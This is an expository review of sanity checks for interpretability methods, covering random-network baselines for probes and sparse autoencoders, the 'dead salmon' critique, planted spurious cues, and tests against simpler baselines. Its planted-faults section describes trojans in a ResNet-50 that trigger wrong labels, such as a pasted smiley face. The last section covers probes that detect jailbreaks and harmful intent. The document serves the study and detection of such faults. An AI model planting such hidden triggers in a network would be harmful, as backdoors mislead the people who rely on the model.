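Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agreed that probes need controls but objected to this one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but its random label never changes, so the control task lacks the ambiguity that makes real language harder. The new probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74.5% on the control task, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on parts of speech. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A likely reason is that the activations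 reveal which word is present, so success on the control task doesn't come from the probe alone.

High selectivity makes it less likely that a probe has only memorized words, but it's an unreliable way to rank probes, and it can't show that the network uses the property. Researchers introduced these controls fairly early. Linear probes of language models date from about 2016, and by 2018 some researchers were comparing probe results with those from random representations.

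### SAEs on networks that never learned

Researchers began using random networks as a baseline for SAEs almost immediately. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues found that automatic interpretability scores clearly separated a trained one-layer language model from a random one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), and found that the gap narrowed in the larger models.

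Researchers replaced each model's weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals, then trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the activations. Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of 100 features from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether marked words in a passage activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell close to chance only when the researchers ran the trained model with a new random vector for each occurrence of a word.

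That exception suggests why random networks do so well. A random network still tends to give the same word similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a feature for "Tuesday", and a language model can describe it perfectly. Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words, using the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the activation that falls on word i. If all of it falls on one word, H is 0, and if it is spread evenly over eight words, H is 3. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. In random models it stayed low.

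So the SAEs found different things in trained and random networks, but the usual scores didn't capture the difference. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score doesn't show that the features reflect anything the model learned, not that SAEs fail. They also cite work on chess in which SAEs extracted considerably more structure from trained models than from random ones.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, an ICML 2026 paper, began with a case where they knew the right answer. They generated artificial activations by adding up known features, each a random direction in a space of 100 dimensions. There were 3,200 features, of which about 20 were active at a time. The SAEs had the correct number of features and the correct target for how many should be active. The usual measure of success is

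explained variance = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the activations)

When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of SAE reached about 0.71. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all among the most common, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK, a close variant, found a good match for only 3 of the 3,200 features.

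An SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features because combinations of other directions can produce the same activations. For example, if the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), an SAE with the directions (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) can reproduce each feature by combining two directions, though none of the three matches a true feature. Limiting the number of active features should discourage such substitutes. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK does better because it applies a strict limit to every input, whereas BatchTopK applies its limit to a whole batch. TopK's success also shows that the failure isn't inherent to SAEs. But Heap and colleagues had mostly used TopK, so choosing TopK doesn't fix the interpretability score.

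Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues made parts of the SAE random. In one version, the features' directions stayed at their random starting values. In a second, the patterns that activate each feature were random. In a third, the directions could move only slightly from their starting values. The table compares these baselines with fully trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B.

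| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model's answers | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The partly random SAEs in the third version could still move a long way toward real features. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the start (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). The results are strong evidence that the four measures can't be used to confirm an SAE's features, but weaker evidence that trained SAEs learn nothing more than the baselines. If an SAE had clearly beaten the baselines, that would have shown that its learned directions matter for the task, but not that the model uses those directions. These baselines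 are easy to build, but they appeared about three years after SAEs became popular.

### The dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found apparent responses in its brain. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number of them. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability research has the same weakness and some deeper ones.

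For their version of the dead salmon experiment, Méloux and colleagues used BERT with random weights. They ran it on 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, averaged the activations over each sentence, and reduced each layer to its principal components. Several components correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual 5% threshold. Such correlations can easily arise by chance. With 50 components in each of 12 layers, for instance, there would be 600 tests, and about 30 would pass by chance alone. They acknowledge that a standard correction for multiple tests removes the correlations they found.

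A probe trained on the same random network predicted sentiment better than chance, and this result is harder to dismiss. The activations of a random network still depend on the words in the sentence, and the probe can use a word like "awful" even after the network has scrambled it, so its accuracy is real but doesn't come from anything BERT learned.

Méloux and colleagues therefore propose comparing a result with what the same method finds in random networks, not with guessing. The researcher chooses a measure of success T, such as the accuracy of a probe, and computes it for the trained network. They then repeat the whole analysis on B copies of the network with random weights, and calculate

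p = (1 + number of random networks with T at least as high) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none do, it is 1/101. Twenty random networks are enough to reach the 5% threshold if none of them match, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

They tried this with 100 random networks on three probing tasks. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better. The third task repeated an earlier study of whether language models represent geography, and the last layers of Pythia-160M clearly beat the random versions. A failure on this test doesn't mean that the information is missing. For example, much of the information about parts of speech is already in the word vectors that enter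 the first layer.

They call passing the test "a low bar" because it shows only that a method finds more in the trained network than in random ones, and several incompatible explanations can pass. In their example, two components, A and B, each copy an input X that is 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if either component is 1. If a researcher switches off either component, the other still reproduces the output. The circuit through A and the circuit through B are both faithful and are the same size, so preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them.

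A different intervention identifies the right circuit. If X is 0 and the researcher forces A to be 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B would output 0. Forcing B to be 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit containing both. GPT-2's backup heads on the names task are a real example of such redundancy. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits. Until someone finds them, Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report all the explanations that fit, along with the uncertainty, instead of picking one.

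They also point out that random weights are only one possible comparison. Researchers can randomize a single block, use a partly trained version of the model, or randomly rotate a layer's activations, as Bau and colleagues did with AlexNet in 2017. Each comparison tests something different, and a rotation takes almost no compute.

### Planted faults

Tests on random networks can show that a method reports patterns the network hasn't learned. To test whether a method detects what a network has learned, researchers need a network with a known fault. Some researchers ran such tests when they introduced their methods. LIME's inventors trained a classifier to recognize wolves by the snow in the pictures, and Kim and colleagues wrote captions on pictures to test TCAV. Harder tests, which compared many methods or hid the fault from the people looking for it, came only after saliency maps were in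 wide use.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class as a misleading cue. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to other pictures made it switch to that class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

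For the tag on hand X-rays, saliency maps of the faulty network resembled a map that highlights only the tag, with a structural similarity of 0.65 for the plain gradient and 0.81 for guided backpropagation. But maps of the normal network, which ignored the tag, also resembled that tag-only map, with similarities of 0.56 and 0.61. Someone who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have had trouble telling whether the network was faulty. None of the saliency methods reliably revealed the blur.

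The researchers also compared maps of the faulty and normal networks on pictures without the cue, since a user who doesn't know about a cue may have no pictures that contain it. They concluded that the maps give no useful warning on such pictures. Their numbers support this a little less clearly. On hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation, but the maps from the other methods did differ, with similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the paper's own rule of thumb. Such a difference helps only someone who has a normal network for comparison and can work out what the difference means.

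When the researchers tested for the tag and the stripes, TCAV detected both and raised fewer false alarms, but it missed the blur. When they tested only medically relevant concepts, the faulty and normal networks looked alike.

They then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model, and some received a warning about possible misleading cues. The table gives the median answers.

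| Explanation shown | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations made people somewhat more doubtful of the faulty network, but not enough to reject it. Only people given both a warning and TCAV scores rejected it. In response, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) introduced a measure of how far explanations of faulty and normal networks diverge, and argued that some explanation methods may reveal unknown cues after all. The measure can show that explanations contain a trace of the fault, but not that people would notice it.

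Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes a network give a particular wrong answer when an image contains a trigger. Four triggers were small pictures pasted into the image, such as a smiley face that made the network label any image a bullfrog. Four were visual styles, such as the texture of elephant skin, and four were objects that occur naturally in photographs, such as a fork. The pasted pictures worked 92% to 98% of the time, the styles 82% to 100% and the natural objects 31% to 43%.

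The first test was easy because the images given to the 16 attribution methods already contained a pasted trigger. It measured how well each method's map matched the trigger's location and compared the result with that of an edge detector. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records the change in the model's score, consistently beat the edge detector. Five others, including the plain gradient and LIME, did somewhat better than it on average. Guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and most other gradient methods did not beat it on average.

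In practice, people looking for a trojan rarely have an image that contains the trigger, so Casper and colleagues also tested nine methods that construct images likely to set off the wrong answer, including several versions of feature visualization. They showed the images to 1,000 people and asked them to pick each trigger from eight options. Each method's images went to 100 people, and another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods. People who saw images from a single method were right at most 50% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. One standard kind of feature visualization was among the worst methods, and visualizing neurons inside the network helped less than visualizing the output neuron for the wrong answer. No method worked for triggers that were visual styles.

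The most successful methods came from research on fooling networks. Casper had helped develop them, including two in this paper, so the team had an interest in how the methods ranked, though not in the low scores. The exact percentages may not carry over to other settings because the test used only 12 trojans and multiple-choice questions.

Finding a planted fault shows that a method can find faults of that kind. Real faults may be harder to find, because networks learn trojans unusually strongly and people looking for real faults don't have eight possible answers to choose from. Failure isn't conclusive either, since a method that misses a planted trigger, such as a fork, might still catch a subtler fault that the researchers didn't think to plant. Even so, this is one of the few tests in which researchers know the right answer and also check whether people can find it.

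### Losing to something simpler

The edge detector showed that an elaborate method may do no better than a trivial one. For SAEs, the comparison that attracted most attention was with linear probes. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' messages, including messages with jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safety training) that were absent from the training data. They had hoped that a classifier using a few SAE features would handle new jailbreaks better than an ordinary probe. An ordinary probe uses all the activations, so it might pick up accidental patterns in its training examples, whereas a feature for harmful requests should stay relevant.

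The ordinary probes outperformed the sparse autoencoders (SAEs), with nearly perfect results, and needed less compute. The Google DeepMind team gave lower priority to basic research on SAEs as a result of this and similar work. An earlier progress update had listed the team's two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and studying their basic science, so the practical comparison came after the team had already done a lot of work on the method.

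Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for other tasks where SAEs might have an advantage. SAEs at first seemed to help with spotting misleading correlations, finding badly labeled data and classifying whole passages, but simple alternatives did about as well. The team writes in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they had worked hard on a baseline. They say they had hoped SAEs would do better, which makes the result more convincing. But the study isn't fully independent of the DeepMind post, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda are authors of both. AxBench, where SAEs did worse than a difference of means, came from a different group.

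Kantamneni and colleagues note that there had previously been surprisingly few negative results on practical tasks. The positive results each came from studying a single example in detail, with baselines of varying quality. The older methods had a similar history. Researchers had been synthesizing images to explain neurons for more than ten years before Borowski and colleagues found that ordinary photographs worked better.

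A method that beats a strong baseline on a task is useful for that task, whether or not it describes the network correctly. A method that loses may still be useful for other tasks. Probes have an advantage in detecting harmful intent because researchers already know what they are looking for and have labeled examples, while the main attraction of SAEs is that they might find something nobody thought to label. A fair test of that ability would need a fault the investigators don't know about and a rival method that also works without labels.
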